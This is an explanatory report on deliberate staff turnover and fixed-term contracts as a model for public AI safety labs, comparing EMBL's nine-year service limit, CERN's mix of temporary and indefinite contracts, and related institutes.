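# Fixed-term contracts and deliberate turnover as a staffing model for public research labs

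## What deliberate turnover means and why a public AI safety lab might want it

Deliberate turnover is a staffing policy under which an organisation hires most of its people for a limited number of years and intends them to leave afterwards. Some well-known public laboratories work this way. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), a life-science organisation funded by a group of mostly European states, caps most staff contracts at nine years. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, combines short fellowships and limited-duration posts with a narrower route to permanent employment. Staff train and do research at these laboratories, then take what they have learned to another employer.

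Since 2023 several governments have set up public AI safety labs, which test advanced AI models or research how to make them safe. Various groups want a much larger international lab, often called a "CERN for AI". The founders of such a lab have to decide whether to copy CERN's staffing model. The decision is harder than in biology or particle physics because the companies whose models the lab tests are obvious next employers for its departing staff.

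### Contracts, limits and resignations

A fixed-term contract ends on a set date unless the employer renews it, while an indefinite contract has no end date and is in effect permanent. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a typical fixed-term contract for someone with experience of scientific software. It was full time, lasted 12 months and paid £45,505 to £51,241 a year.

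A fixed-term contract doesn't necessarily mean that the employer wants turnover. Many fixed-term posts exist because a grant runs out, and the employer would gladly keep the person if more money came. Deliberate turnover needs an additional rule, usually a service limit, which caps the total time a person may work for the organisation, however often it renews the contract. A researcher on renewable three-year contracts could stay for twenty years if the law allowed it, but a nine-year service limit would require them to leave after nine years, regardless of the quality of their work or the size of the budget.

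Fellowships and secondments are also temporary by nature. A fellowship is a short appointment, usually of two or three years, meant mainly to train an early-career researcher or engineer. A secondment is a temporary posting away from an employer, to which the person then returns. *SMARTHEP* (2026) describes secondments in a doctoral training network in particle physics, where students spent several months under a supervisor at another institution or company in the network. One company, Ximantis, hosted two students and spent considerable time on them for little immediate commercial gain, though the work led to joint articles. A researcher based at another company, Verizon Connect, spent a period in academia.

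For staff, these arrangements differ most when the term ends. A secondee has a job to return to, while a fellow or fixed-term employee has to find one and will take the best offer. A lab that uses secondments therefore has a fair idea where its staff will take their knowledge next, but it has to host people who still answer to another organisation.

Deliberate turnover differs from ordinary resignation, but the turnover rate, the share of staff who leave in a year, counts both. Two labs could each lose a fifth of their staff annually, one through resignations and the other through expired contracts. When people resign, managers can try to keep a valued colleague with more money or a better project, but they get little warning, and the people with the best outside offers tend to go first. When contracts expire, managers know the date in advance and can arrange a successor and a handover, but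 they lose the person they most want to keep on the same terms as everyone else. People also resign under a service limit. Someone who must leave in year five may well leave in year three if a good offer comes then.

### What a public AI safety lab does

The UK AI Security Institute, which the government launched at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in 2023, is the obvious example. Its 2026 job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* describes it as the largest and best-funded team in the world working on the risks of advanced AI, based inside government with direct lines to the prime minister's office. Another advertisement, *Research Scientist, AISI*, lists the risks its staff assess: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, chemical and biological threats that AI makes worse, large-scale disruption of society, and loss of control over very capable systems.

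Much of the work is measurement, though the AI Security Institute also researches safeguards, alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend) and control (limiting the harm it can do if it does not). In one recent study, the institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the leading closed models. Two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Such findings date quickly, and so does some of the expertise behind them. This is one reason to want a steady inflow of new people. It also means that some of the knowledge lost when someone leaves would have become outdated anyway.

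*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes how the AI Security Institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they build more powerful AI agents, amid growing calls for regulation. The institute's staff depend on the companies they examine. It hires from the same small pool as frontier companies, those that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It advertises that its more than 100 technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

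The companies also pay far more. The AI Security Institute offered a research scientist between £85,000 and £135,000 a year. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), a report from the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, describes companies like Google DeepMind offering top researchers millions of dollars in equity to change employer. Very few people get such offers, so the typical pay gap is smaller. But a lab of a hundred or so specialists may depend heavily on a handful of people who could get them.

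To find a danger before the public meets it, testers need a model before its release, and only the developer can supply it. The AI Security Institute speaks of "priority access to top models" and has signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, but its access depends on developers' consent. In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from the two companies, and noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. An AI tester may therefore need a future employer's permission to do the work, which a physicist at CERN does not need to switch on the collider.

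### The proposals for a "CERN for AI"

So far, only national institutes exist. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, pointed out after the 2024 Seoul AI summit that no single global institution promotes or researches safer AI. An institution that might fill this gap is popularly called a "CERN for AI", but people use the name for very different institutions. Rüland, in *How to lobby for large international science projects*, describes "multiple, and in part clashing, visions".

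In its most ambitious sense, the name means a single place where the most powerful models are built. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes an international project that would centralise frontier training runs in one facility, with a separate agency to monitor everyone else. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, sketches a growing coalition of companies and countries that would first secure chips and data centres, then work out how to make AI safe, and only after that build systems well beyond human ability. The idea has some sympathy inside the companies. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, telling an interviewer at Davos of an old dream that developers would "collaborate, you know, in a scientific way" as human-level AI came near.

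Others use "CERN for AI" to mean a European laboratory that would catch up with the Americans, or a meeting place for researchers who already have jobs. EMBL's *A European strategy for AI in science* (2025) applies the name to the existing family of European research organisations and proposes building a federation of centres on that base. The European Commission has used it for a series of supercomputers and a bundle of research grants. Hoos and Irgens, chair and vice-chair of the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CAIRNE, formerly CLAIRE), dismiss this use of the name as playing with words. The founders of CAIRNE, a researchers' association, have campaigned for a CERN for AI since 2017.

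The clearest staffing idea is in an early plan by the association CLAIRE for a central hub with a very large data centre and robotics laboratories. The hub would have no permanent scientific staff. Researchers at every level of seniority would come from member laboratories for a period, share knowledge, and take what they learned home. According to the plan, a hub without permanent scientists does not drain talent from the laboratories that supply its researchers. The plan includes programmers and hardware specialists as support staff but does not specify whether they would be permanent. It also sets no length for visits and does not address what happens if a visitor gets an offer from a company and never returns to their home laboratory.

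Hoos and Irgens made the point again in early 2026, when they named six attributes behind CERN's success. One is that scientists come to CERN from all over Europe for shorter or longer periods and then return to their "home institutions, research groups and companies". This describes CERN's visitors better than its employees. *The Human Capital Accumulation at Research Infrastructures* (2025) explains that the visiting scientists whom CERN calls users are not on its staff. They spend limited periods on site and do part of the project work at their own institutes, and doctoral students stay affiliated with their universities. A lab that copies this part of CERN's model would be copying an arrangement for people who already have a home institution, which fixed-term employees do not have when their contracts end.

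The Centre for Future Generations took the opposite approach, which was to bring people together and pay them well. Juijn and colleagues budgeted for 3,000 staff at an average cost of €500,000 a year each, or €4.5 billion of a total of €31.5 billion over three years. That average is far above the British pay scale, even allowing for the difference between a salary and the full cost of employing someone. They wanted a single dedicated talent hub, famous scientists in senior posts who could persuade others to leave industry, and a head of infrastructure hired directly from a large technology company. They knew that AI specialists were moving quickly from the public sector to the private one, and they proposed to counter this with money and computing power.

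The follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), borrows from DARPA, the American defence research agency, and its imitators. A programme director would defend a plan through a three-month trial, then run the programme with great freedom for five to seven years. DARPA employs its programme managers for only a few years at a time, so its people rotate as well as its projects, but *Building CERN for AI* does not list this among the features worth copying. Its chapter on research structure limits the length of the programme but gives no contract length for the director or the researchers.

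Petropoulos and colleagues lean towards continuity where the work is secret or builds up slowly. They would have in-house teams scale up large models, because some knowledge "only comes from dedicated teams working together long-term". Their plan does include rotation for an advisory body called the Mission Alignment Board. Its members would leave at staggered intervals and propose their own successors, so that the board keeps its institutional memory, which is the knowledge held in its people, records and routines, including what nobody has written down.

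Brundage writes that people move between companies so often that secrets are hard to keep, and that a merged project might have to compartmentalize its technical knowledge so that any one leaker or defector could take only part of it. Deliberate turnover would worsen this problem because informed people would leave every year. EMBL's example has had surprisingly little influence in AI. ELLIS, a rival group of European researchers, did model itself on EMBL, but Rüland mentions only the networked structure, not the fixed-term contracts.

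### What supporters hope for and critics fear

Deliberate turnover could spread skill and safety practice to other organizations. Suppose a lab trains someone for five years to test models for dangerous abilities, and that person then joins a frontier company. The company gains an employee who knows what a careful outside test looks like and may insist on one when a release date is close. Other leavers go to universities, regulators or foreign governments, and the total number of competent people grows. That matters in a field where Juijn and colleagues call the supply of talent "painfully limited". Safety research may also go better close to the systems it concerns, and a public lab that kept every good safety researcher for life would take them away from the places where those systems are built.

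The fear is that taxpayers will cover a researcher's salary, supervision and computing time, then a company will hire the trained specialist and the lab will lose what that person knew. Someone who can find out why a model fails can often make it more capable, and the new employer decides which of the two they work on. The knowledge the lab loses includes which of last year's alarming results came from a faulty test and which company contacts give straight answers.

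Both accounts can be true of the same person. The disagreement is about how many leavers go to frontier companies, what they do there, and what they would have done without a service limit. Many would have left anyway at current salaries, so a service limit should be compared with the turnover a lab would have had without one, which would rarely have been zero.

Someone drawing up the rules has roughly these matters to settle, and the early answers constrain the later ones:

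1. What the turnover is for.
2. Which posts it covers, and which stay permanent.
3. How many years people may stay, and how many departures a year follow from that.
4. What employment law allows, and what a fair employer owes people who have to go.
5. How much turnover public AI safety institutes have already.
6. How much of the training ends up benefiting frontier companies.
7. Whether former staff carry safety practices into those companies.
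8. How the lab keeps its knowledge when the people who hold it leave.
9. Which post-employment restrictions to impose, meaning rules on what leavers may do, whom they may work for and what they may disclose.

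## Deciding what turnover is for: EMBL's nine-year limit

A service limit can serve several purposes, and the purpose determines most of the other rules. For example, a lab that wants new ideas has no reason to make its payroll staff leave, and a lab that wants to train people for other employers needs those employers to have jobs for them. EMBL is a good case to study because its planners gave their reasons in 1965 and it has applied a strict limit for about forty years.

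### The four reasons and the objection

EMBL grew out of worry about emigration. In 1962 two physicists, Leo Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, who then ran CERN, discussed how new American laboratories were drawing away Europe's best scientists. Szilard suggested that biologists copy CERN, where European countries had pooled their money to stay competitive in physics. Three years later a committee of biologists around John Kendrew, a Nobel laureate from Cambridge, proposed a European laboratory where most staff would hold temporary contracts and then return to their national systems. In EMBL's *Twenty Years On* (1994), an anniversary history, the staff writer David States gives four reasons for this:

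1. Newcomers would keep bringing fresh ideas.
2. The laboratory could adapt quickly to new scientific trends.
3. Europe would gain a significant number of independent research posts, which would help to reverse the "brain drain" to the United States.
4. Europe would gain a pool of highly trained molecular biologists. States calls this the most important reason.

New ideas and flexibility benefit the laboratory itself, whereas independent posts and a pool of trained people benefit the countries that pay for it. These aims can conflict. A laboratory run only for its own research would keep its best people as long as it could, but one that trains people for the rest of Europe has to let them go, preferably while they still have time to establish themselves elsewhere.

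Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom worried about the cost and about losing money and staff from their national laboratories. The case for a shared laboratory was also weaker than in physics, because biology had nothing like CERN's accelerators, which no country could easily afford alone. Temporary contracts partly addressed the worry about staff, since scientists would leave the laboratory after a few years and return home better trained.

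Besides making that promise, the planners had to shrink the laboratory, phase in its growth and add large shared instruments to win the argument. According to States, Ken Holmes's early experiments in Hamburg, which used X-rays from a particle accelerator to study biological structures, were a decisive help. The founders of an international AI safety lab should expect the same objection from national institutes, and a clause about temporary contracts probably won't be enough to settle it.

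### How the limit became strict

Kendrew became the first director general when EMBL was founded in 1974. He hoped to build the staff around a small group of senior scientists, but few would leave established posts for a laboratory that had no building yet. So he recruited people at the start of their careers, many of them returning from fellowships in the United States. Kai Simons came from Finland in 1975, aged 35. He expected to spend three years at EMBL and go home once conditions in Finland improved, but he never moved back.

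Most of these early contracts had an end date, but there were no clear rules about extensions. By the early 1980s the first wave of recruits was starting to leave, and some people at EMBL felt that the time limits put off senior candidates and stopped the laboratory from keeping its best young researchers. Lennart Philipson, who became director general in 1982, thought permanent contracts were tempting but would undermine the laboratory's training role. He introduced short contracts for nearly all staff, renewable after a review up to a maximum of nine years.

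In the editorial *The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL)*, Schultz (2014), then a research group leader there, dates the limit from the mid-1980s and lists scientists, administrators and technicians among the people it covers. The 1965 reasons don't obviously apply to administrators, since an accountant who stays for fifteen years does not stop the laboratory from entering a new field. The best case for including administrators is that they too take useful experience to other European institutes, and perhaps that a single rule for everyone is easier to defend.

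EMBL's most famous result came before the strict limit. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus ran their genetic experiments on fruit-fly embryos there in the late 1970s and later won a Nobel Prize for them. Their success supports giving young scientists independence and letting them take risks, but it isn't evidence for or against making them leave after nine years.

Today the terms differ by post. Group leaders, the scientists who run EMBL's small research teams, start with a five-year contract that includes six months' probation, according to EMBL's *Group leader recruitment*. They can stay for up to nine years if the Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, reviews them favourably. In 2026, EMBL offered one administrative post for three years, renewable to a maximum of nine. Some project posts are much shorter, lasting only as long as the project.

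The nine-year limit covers time "as a staff member". EMBL counts PhD students and postdocs (researchers on fellowships after a doctorate) separately from staff, so a person could apparently train there first and start the nine years afterwards. A lab that adopts the rule should state whether time on a fellowship counts toward the limit.

EMBL also spends a lot to make short stays productive. It pays for the group leader, a technician, two PhD students on average and a year of a postdoc's time, which is enough for a group of four or five people without outside grants. Central facilities provide microscopy, DNA sequencing and other expensive services, so new group leaders don't lose years raising money for equipment. Iain Mattaj, then director general, said in EMBL's fortieth-anniversary magazine in 2014 that people have to be able to succeed in a short time, and that this constrains how the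 laboratory organises itself. A lab that copied the limit without this support would lose people without getting productive years from them first.

### The people who stay longer

Mattaj joined EMBL in 1985 and had been there for 29 years by the time of that interview. According to EMBL's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Peer Bork, a computational biologist, arrived on a fellowship in 1991 and stayed for more than 30 years. He headed a research unit from 2001 to 2021, directed the Heidelberg site from 2020 and was interim director general from March 2025 until his death in January 2026. Simons, who had planned on three years, stayed for about 25.

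Nearly all of the people who stayed longest ran programmes, units, sites or the whole laboratory. Some less prominent staff also stayed beyond nine years. *Alumni Impact Report 2017* (Miller and Hadley, 2017) lists a team leader who stayed from 1991 to 2004 and a group leader who stayed from 1991 to 2001. It also lists a personal assistant who worked at EMBL from 1974 to 1998, though she started before the strict limit.

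EMBL also has a formal group of Senior Scientists. According to EMBL's *Senior Scientists*, they have a statutory duty to advise the director general on the appointment and promotion of faculty, and they meet the heads of units six times a year. The page does not give their contract length. But the careers above show that many of the people who chose and promoted temporary colleagues had been at EMBL for decades. They could remember why an earlier programme failed or which kinds of recruit had done well.

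This makes EMBL a mixed system, in which a small, long-serving leadership manages a large staff that turns over. A lab that copied only the nine-year limit would leave out the long-serving leadership. The exemptions also need rules, because the people with the best outside offers will otherwise negotiate them individually.

Former staff can also return as leaders. Anthony Hyman led a group at EMBL in the 1990s and left in 1999. He was one of the four founding directors of a Max Planck institute in Dresden and, according to EMBL's announcement, returned to EMBL in March 2026 as director general. A returning employee knows the culture and has seen how other places work, but a lab can't count on one coming back.

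### Who makes up the 20% who leave each year

*Integrating European Life Sciences*, a chapter in EMBL's 2022–2026 programme, credits the nine-year model with the departure of 20% of EMBL's "highly-skilled and trained personnel" every year. This is the figure people are most likely to borrow, but the chapter doesn't specify whether it includes students and postdocs, who would leave regardless of the limit.

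The 2025 staff statistics help to narrow this down. In full-time equivalents, EMBL had 1,990 personnel: 1,256 staff members, 282 postdocs, 232 PhD students, 94 diploma students and trainees, and 126 people in a category called supernumeraries and ancillaries. That year 58 PhD students graduated and 45 postdocs left, 103 people in all. If 20% is still the right overall rate, the number of staff members who leave depends heavily on whom it covers:

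| Whom the 20% covers | People in 2025 | Leavers a year | Implied turnover rate among staff members |
|---|---|---|---|
| All personnel | 1,990 | 398 | roughly 6% to 23% |
| Staff members, postdocs and PhD students | 1,770 | 354 | about 20% |
| Staff members only | 1,256 | 251 | 20% |

The top row gives a range because it depends on how many of the 220 trainees and supernumeraries leave within the year. If all of them do, about 75 of the 398 leavers are staff members. If none do, about 295 are.

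The top row fits EMBL's vocabulary best. Its annual report and the *Highlights Report 2025* (2026) from EMBL-EBI, its bioinformatics institute near Cambridge, both count students and trainees as personnel. The phrase "highly-skilled and trained" might exclude people who are still in training, but the 20% probably includes students and postdocs, so the turnover rate among staff members could be much lower.

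Even a reliable turnover rate for staff members would count both people who reached the limit and people who left earlier for a better job. If everyone stayed for the full nine years, only about a ninth, or 11%, would leave each year, so a true rate of 20% would mean that most people leave early. Anyone who wants to measure the effect of the limit itself would need to ask EMBL how many staff members leave each year because they have reached year nine.

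### Where former staff go

According to the same programme chapter, nearly 81% of leavers enter the workforce of EMBL's member states. The annual report for 2025 gives a similar figure, 81.5%, but for the share of former staff who live in member or associate member states. EMBL knows the location of 6,006 former staff. By 2015 it had lost track of about a third of its former staff, and the people it could not find may have had different careers from the rest.

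Neither number measures whether people went home. A Finnish biologist who settles in Germany counts as a gain for the member states, although Finland has lost a scientist. The ministers who objected in the 1960s were worried about that kind of loss. EMBL has about thirty member and associate states, so it could report 81% even if a few rich countries received most of the leavers.

For Europe as a whole, the record looks better. In the 2015 survey behind Miller and Hadley's report, 84% of respondents came from member, associate or prospective member states and 83% lived in one, so Europe had gained about as many respondents as it had lost. Since then EMBL has started to recruit widely outside its membership, and in 2025 nearly a third of its personnel were nationals of non-member states. If they settle in Europe as often as earlier leavers did, the member states will gain scientists.

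In the most careful study of careers, *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* (2023), EMBL researchers Lu, Velten and colleagues traced 2,284 people who finished a PhD or postdoc there between 1997 and 2020. They searched for each person online and found a current role for 89%. Of those, 60% worked in the European Union, 20% elsewhere in Europe and 11% in the United States. Of all 2,284, 27.8% led academic research teams and 14.5% did research in industry.

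Lu and colleagues also compared EMBL with universities that publish similar data. Among people who earned PhDs between 2000 and 2005, 37% of EMBL's graduates were leading research teams, and 34% of Stanford's were in research-focused faculty jobs. For PhDs from 2011 to 2015, the figures were 11% and 13%. At least by this measure, EMBL trains students about as successfully as good universities do, and newer graduates of both find it harder to get such posts.

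This is good evidence about EMBL's training programmes, but it is barely relevant to the nine-year limit. PhD students and postdocs leave any laboratory when their training ends, and Lu and colleagues did not study the technicians, administrators and group leaders whom the limit forces out.

Miller and Hadley's survey does cover those people, though less rigorously. EMBL invited 3,684 members of its alumni association to take part, and a third answered. Among former scientific staff, 76% worked in academia or research institutes and 16% in industry. For technical staff (bioinformaticians, curators, technicians and engineers), the shares were 52% and 33%, so they were about twice as likely as scientists to work in industry. EMBL's overall average may therefore not apply to a public AI safety lab, which needs many engineers.

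Some people who left EMBL took its methods with them. Simons and Francis Stewart moved to Dresden around 2000 with their whole laboratories and many of their support staff, and a former EMBL administrator who works at the university there credits them with changing the direction of the university's research. In the survey, 13% of respondents said EMBL had inspired them to introduce a new administrative structure or a policy on recruitment or turnover. But they were describing their own influence, and people who join an alumni association and answer its survey are likely to think well of the institution. EMBL has produced a pool of trained people, but nobody has shown how much smaller that pool would be with a looser limit.

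### Chemistry as a test of flexibility

Schultz gives an example of how turnover lets a laboratory change direction. In EMBL's early years, its chemists mostly supplied services to biologists, such as doing protein chemistry for crystallography and synthesizing short strands of DNA. By the mid-1990s, commercial suppliers had taken over most of this work, and the chemistry labs "fell silent". One offshoot flourished, in which Matthias Mann and colleagues used mass spectrometry to identify proteins. Their methods became the basis of a new field, proteomics.

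Biologists later began to use small molecules to study how genes and cells work, and they needed chemists again. Between 2001 and 2008, EMBL set up three experimental chemistry groups and two computational teams, partly because its scientific advisers suggested it. It placed the experimental groups in three different units so that the chemists would work among biologists. EMBL and two Heidelberg partners also built a shared facility that housed a collection of small molecules and the robots to test them.

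The limit probably made the closure easier. EMBL had few permanent chemists to find work for and could let contracts run out as demand fell. Schultz has seen EMBL close or reshape entire research units and attributes its "fabulous flexibility" to the lack of tenure.

But the rebuilding was slow. At least five years passed between the closure and the first new groups, and EMBL needed several more years to finish hiring. Permanent chemists might have noticed the new opportunity sooner and moved into it, or they might have defended their old services and blocked it. We can't tell which, because there is no comparable laboratory with permanent chemists. Schultz also led one of the new groups and so benefited from the system. An institute can tolerate such a gap if its field changes over decades, but an AI safety lab that let its experts on biological weapons leave in a quiet period might need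 them back within months.

### How other institutes have adapted the limit

The Francis Crick Institute, a large biomedical laboratory in London, gives early-career group leaders up to 12 years, with no route to tenure. Paul Nurse, then its director, told Miller and Hadley that this was "an extension of EMBL's approach". Nurse had sat on EMBL's Scientific Advisory Committee for about ten years, so the Crick's choice reflects EMBL's influence more than an outsider's independent judgment. Edith Heard, EMBL's director general until 2025, now leads the Crick.

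EMBL also promotes turnover through its partner institutes, national centres that adopt its model and get its help with recruitment and evaluation. It treats turnover as a core principle of these partnerships, but admits that a turnover system can be hard to set up at national level. Four Nordic partners, in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, together employ 23 group leaders on fixed-term contracts, according to EMBL (2026). In 2018 the same four institutes had about 600 people in 25 research groups, so a rule for group leaders covers only a small part of the workforce.

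The Crick and the Nordic institutes have copied the limit mainly for scientists who choose research topics, where the original reasons for it are strongest. EMBL is more unusual in also applying it to technicians and administrators.

*Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (Rubin and O'Shea, 2019) is the most candid account of a similar system, and it comes from Janelia itself, a biology campus near Washington run by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research funder. Early-career group leaders get five years, and five more if they pass a review. Senior group leaders get seven-year terms, renewable once. At the end of their time, both can compete for funding to take to another institution. Early-career leaders who don't win it get two years of transitional money, worth about $1.5 million.

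Rubin and O'Shea, who both worked for the institute, found that they could recruit excellent scientists without offering tenure. Many gave up tenured posts elsewhere to come. This is a counterexample to the worry at EMBL that limits put off senior people, but Janelia had far more money to offer than most public laboratories.

They also report two problems. Scientists who will need another job want prominent authorship on papers, so they are less willing to spend time on shared work. Janelia also kept drifting back towards ordinary academic habits, with groups protecting successful programmes and taking fewer risks. Fixed terms for young group leaders had not prevented this, so Janelia also put a 15-year limit on each area of research, aiming to replace one area every five years. A lab that wants flexibility may therefore need time limits on its projects more than on its staff contracts.

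### What the limit costs

Most of the testimony in favour of EMBL's limit comes from people who ran the laboratory or did well there. The annual report for 2025 summarises outside experts' reviews of three parts of EMBL. All three summaries are favourable, but they deal with the quality of the science and do not assess the contracts. A fair account of the costs would include people who reached the end of nine years without a good job to go to, but the alumni survey has no category for people looking for work.

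Mattaj credited EMBL's staff association with keeping it "a happy place". Staff representatives at CERN have been much less content with temporary contracts. The CERN Staff Association's *An unsatisfactory contract policy* blamed uncertainty about the future for anxiety, conflict and even health problems. This evidence comes from CERN, but the worry would be familiar to anyone in their eighth year at EMBL with children in a local school.

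EMBL also has to hire constantly to replace the people who leave. Its *HR Excellence in Research* describes recruiting and retaining highly qualified staff as a top priority because the laboratory relies on limited contracts. EMBL can manage this partly because so many people want to come. In 2025 it received 2,949 applications for 49 new PhD places. A lab that struggled to fill its posts the first time would find a service limit much harder to sustain.

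Databases that biologists use for decades are the hardest test of the nine-year limit. In 1980 EMBL started a central collection of DNA sequences, which grew into EMBL-EBI, its bioinformatics institute. EMBL-EBI had 646 personnel in 2025 and answered about 121 million requests for data on an average day. The service has lasted more than five nine-year terms, but some of the people who run such services have less time than the limit allows. EMBL-EBI's advertisement for an *Ensembl dataflow coordinator*, a job on one of its long-running genome resources, offered a three-year contract that depended on a grant.

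EMBL-EBI's *Long-term data preservation* explains that American and Japanese partners hold copies of everything in its European Nucleotide Archive. These copies protect the data if one site loses funding or suffers a disaster, but they don't preserve what staff know, such as why an old record has an odd format. The services have nonetheless kept growing, which suggests that they can withstand the nine-year limit when long-serving leaders, written procedures and outside partners provide continuity. It is unknown how much extra work the limit causes. An AI safety lab with a large store of tests and past results would face a similar problem, and might not be free to share copies abroad.

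EMBL could reconsider the limit in its next five-year programme, which starts in 2027. By EMBL's account, people across the laboratory help to write each programme, the Scientific Advisory Committee reviews it and a council of the member states approves it. So far, EMBL seems likely to keep the limit. It was still advertising posts with a nine-year maximum in 2026, and in October it said regular renewal "has defined the laboratory". It has also advertised a 12-month post, *EC Charter Project Manager*, to measure its practices against the European Charter for Researchers, a code for employers that covers working conditions.

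### What each reason would require in AI safety

To get new ideas from turnover, a lab needs departures among the people who decide what to test and how, and recruits who know something the current staff do not. The founders should first find out how many researchers would resign anyway. They could also bring people in without pushing anyone out. Since 2023 EMBL has hosted 15 long sabbatical visits by professors and other research leaders, who bring new ideas and then return to their own jobs.

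If flexibility is the aim, a nine-year limit is too slow. AI models change so much within a year that a lab has to be able to drop a line of testing and move its staff in months. That requires broad job descriptions, retraining and end dates for projects. A service limit helps only with specialists whose subject is no longer needed and who can't or won't move to another.

For the independent posts, the move from public research to frontier companies is the equivalent of emigration to America. EMBL competed by giving young scientists their own groups and equipment several years before a university would have. An AI safety lab would have to offer comparable freedom, along with enough computing power to use it, the right to publish, and access to unreleased models. Its researchers would also need public posts to move on to. Without them, a time limit would only delay the move to a company by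 a few years, and indefinite contracts would be better at keeping researchers in public research.

A trained pool depends even more on other employers. EMBL's leavers could look for work in universities and institutes across Europe that already employed molecular biologists. The founders of an AI safety lab would need to estimate the likely openings in universities, regulators and other governments' institutes before deciding how many people should leave each year. They would also have to decide which departures count as successes. By EMBL's measure, a tester who left the UK AI Security Institute for Google DeepMind's London office would count as a success, because the tester would still work in the country that paid for the training. A government that set up the institute to check on such companies might prefer to track how many former staff are still doing safety work five years later,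 and who employs them.

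## Dividing posts between temporary and permanent: CERN's system

Once founders know what turnover is for, they have to decide which posts it should cover. EMBL applies one limit to nearly all staff, while CERN sets different maximum stays for different groups and lets some staff compete for permanent contracts. CERN's managers have also changed the limit twice since 2009, so they have had to explain what was wrong with the earlier rules.

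### How long people stay at CERN

According to CERN's *Contract Types*, a guide for applicants, every new contract has an end date, and CERN encourages people to take what they learn back to their home countries. Early-career graduates and fellows usually get 24 months and can stay for at most 36. Staff members start on a fixed-term contract, which CERN calls a limited-duration contract, and can stay on one for up to eight years. During that time, some can apply for an indefinite, or permanent, contract.

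The table below combines these terms with recent headcounts. The trainee figures come from CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). The staff total comes from *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities* (Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues, 2026), an impact study by two consultancies.

| Group | Length of stay | People |
|---|---|---|
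| Interns | 1 to 6 months | about 300 during 2025 |
| Administrative, technical and doctoral students | up to 14 months, apart from doctoral students | 441 in 2025 |
| Graduates and fellows | 24 months, at most 36 | 1,235 in 2025 |
| Staff members | at most 8 years, unless they win an indefinite contract | about 2,700 in 2024 |

In 2019, about two thirds of CERN's 2,660 staff, or nearly 1,800 people, had indefinite contracts. This estimate comes from the average ages in CERN's personnel statistics (CERN, 2020), which were 36.8 for staff on limited-duration contracts, 49.8 for those on indefinite contracts and 45.4 for all staff. CERN also had 770 fellows, so about half of the people it employed were permanent. Permanent contracts are hard to get, but people who get one can stay for decades, so the number of permanent staff builds up over time.

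CERN has increased its turnover mainly by taking on more fellows. In *Excellence* (2013), the CERN Staff Association counted 215 fellows in 2002 and 540 in 2012, while the staff stayed at roughly 2,500. The 2025 figure was higher still, at 1,235, though it isn't strictly comparable because it includes graduates under a revised programme. Since 2023 CERN's budget has listed the cost of graduates and fellows under materials. The Staff Association was already complaining in 2013 that experienced staff had to supervise more and more beginners. A government that capped a safety lab's staff but not its trainees could push the lab into the same position.

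CERN prevents people from holding one fellowship after another. The advertisement for one graduate post, CERN's *Training Programme Associate (EP-CMG-DS-2025-115-GRAE)* (2025), excluded anyone who had already held a fellow or graduate contract. But fellows can move into staff posts, so someone could apparently spend three years as a fellow and eight on a staff contract before having to leave.

### Permanent engineers and temporary scientists

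The preamble to CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007), as amended to 2016, explains why CERN wants both types of contract. Limited-duration contracts let it adjust staff numbers as projects move from one phase to the next. They also give more young people professional experience and allow CERN "to benefit from their knowledge of the latest scientific and technological developments". CERN also needs indefinite contracts because its projects are long and complex and require "the highly specialized professional knowledge of a stable staff".

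CERN's employees build and run the machines, while most of the scientists who use them are visitors. At the end of 2019, only 83 of the 2,660 staff were research physicists, fewer than the 107 research physicists on fellowships. Another 1,196 staff did scientific and engineering work, and 864 did technical work.

A safety lab that copied this division would give its first permanent contracts to the people who run its secure computers, maintain its testing software and look after its past results. Researchers who design new tests would get contracts of a few years. Many universities do nearly the opposite, giving professors tenure while technical staff depend on grants.

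However, CERN loses less by rotating scientists than a safety lab would, because a physicist whose fellowship ends can take a university post and keep working with CERN's data as a visitor. A researcher who leaves a safety lab for a company can hardly keep testing that company's competitors for the government.

### How staff win an indefinite contract

CERN fills its permanent posts through an internal competition. CERN's *Information session for candidates* (2024) describes the steps:

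1. A head of department proposes a permanent post, and the director-general decides whether to open it. CERN must hold this exercise at least once a year, for all departments together. In 2024 it published the vacancies on 1 August.
2. Candidates must already have a limited-duration contract that lasts at least until the end of the year, and must have completed their probation. They can apply only for posts at their own grade or above. They must also be nationals of a full member state. CERN recruits people from associate member states for limited-duration posts, but they can't compete for indefinite ones.
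3. By the end of August, candidates submit a CV and a single page about their motivation and current duties.
4. CERN shortlists people whose skills, qualifications or experience match the vacancy. They then supply their last three performance reports and two references, in which the referees describe examples of their work and assess their long-term potential.
5. Between mid-September and December, a review board interviews each shortlisted candidate for 45 minutes. The board includes a member of a standing panel and representatives of the department and of human resources, with experts from other departments if necessary. It assesses the skills listed in the vacancy and whether the person can contribute to CERN's mission in the long term.
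6. The board makes a recommendation, and the director-general decides.

CERN's employee page *Indefinite Contract* adds that board members must keep names and all other information confidential. But colleagues in a small team may well know they are competing for the same post. The organisers of the 2024 session warned candidates that the process could be challenging and involved "interactions with team or colleagues".

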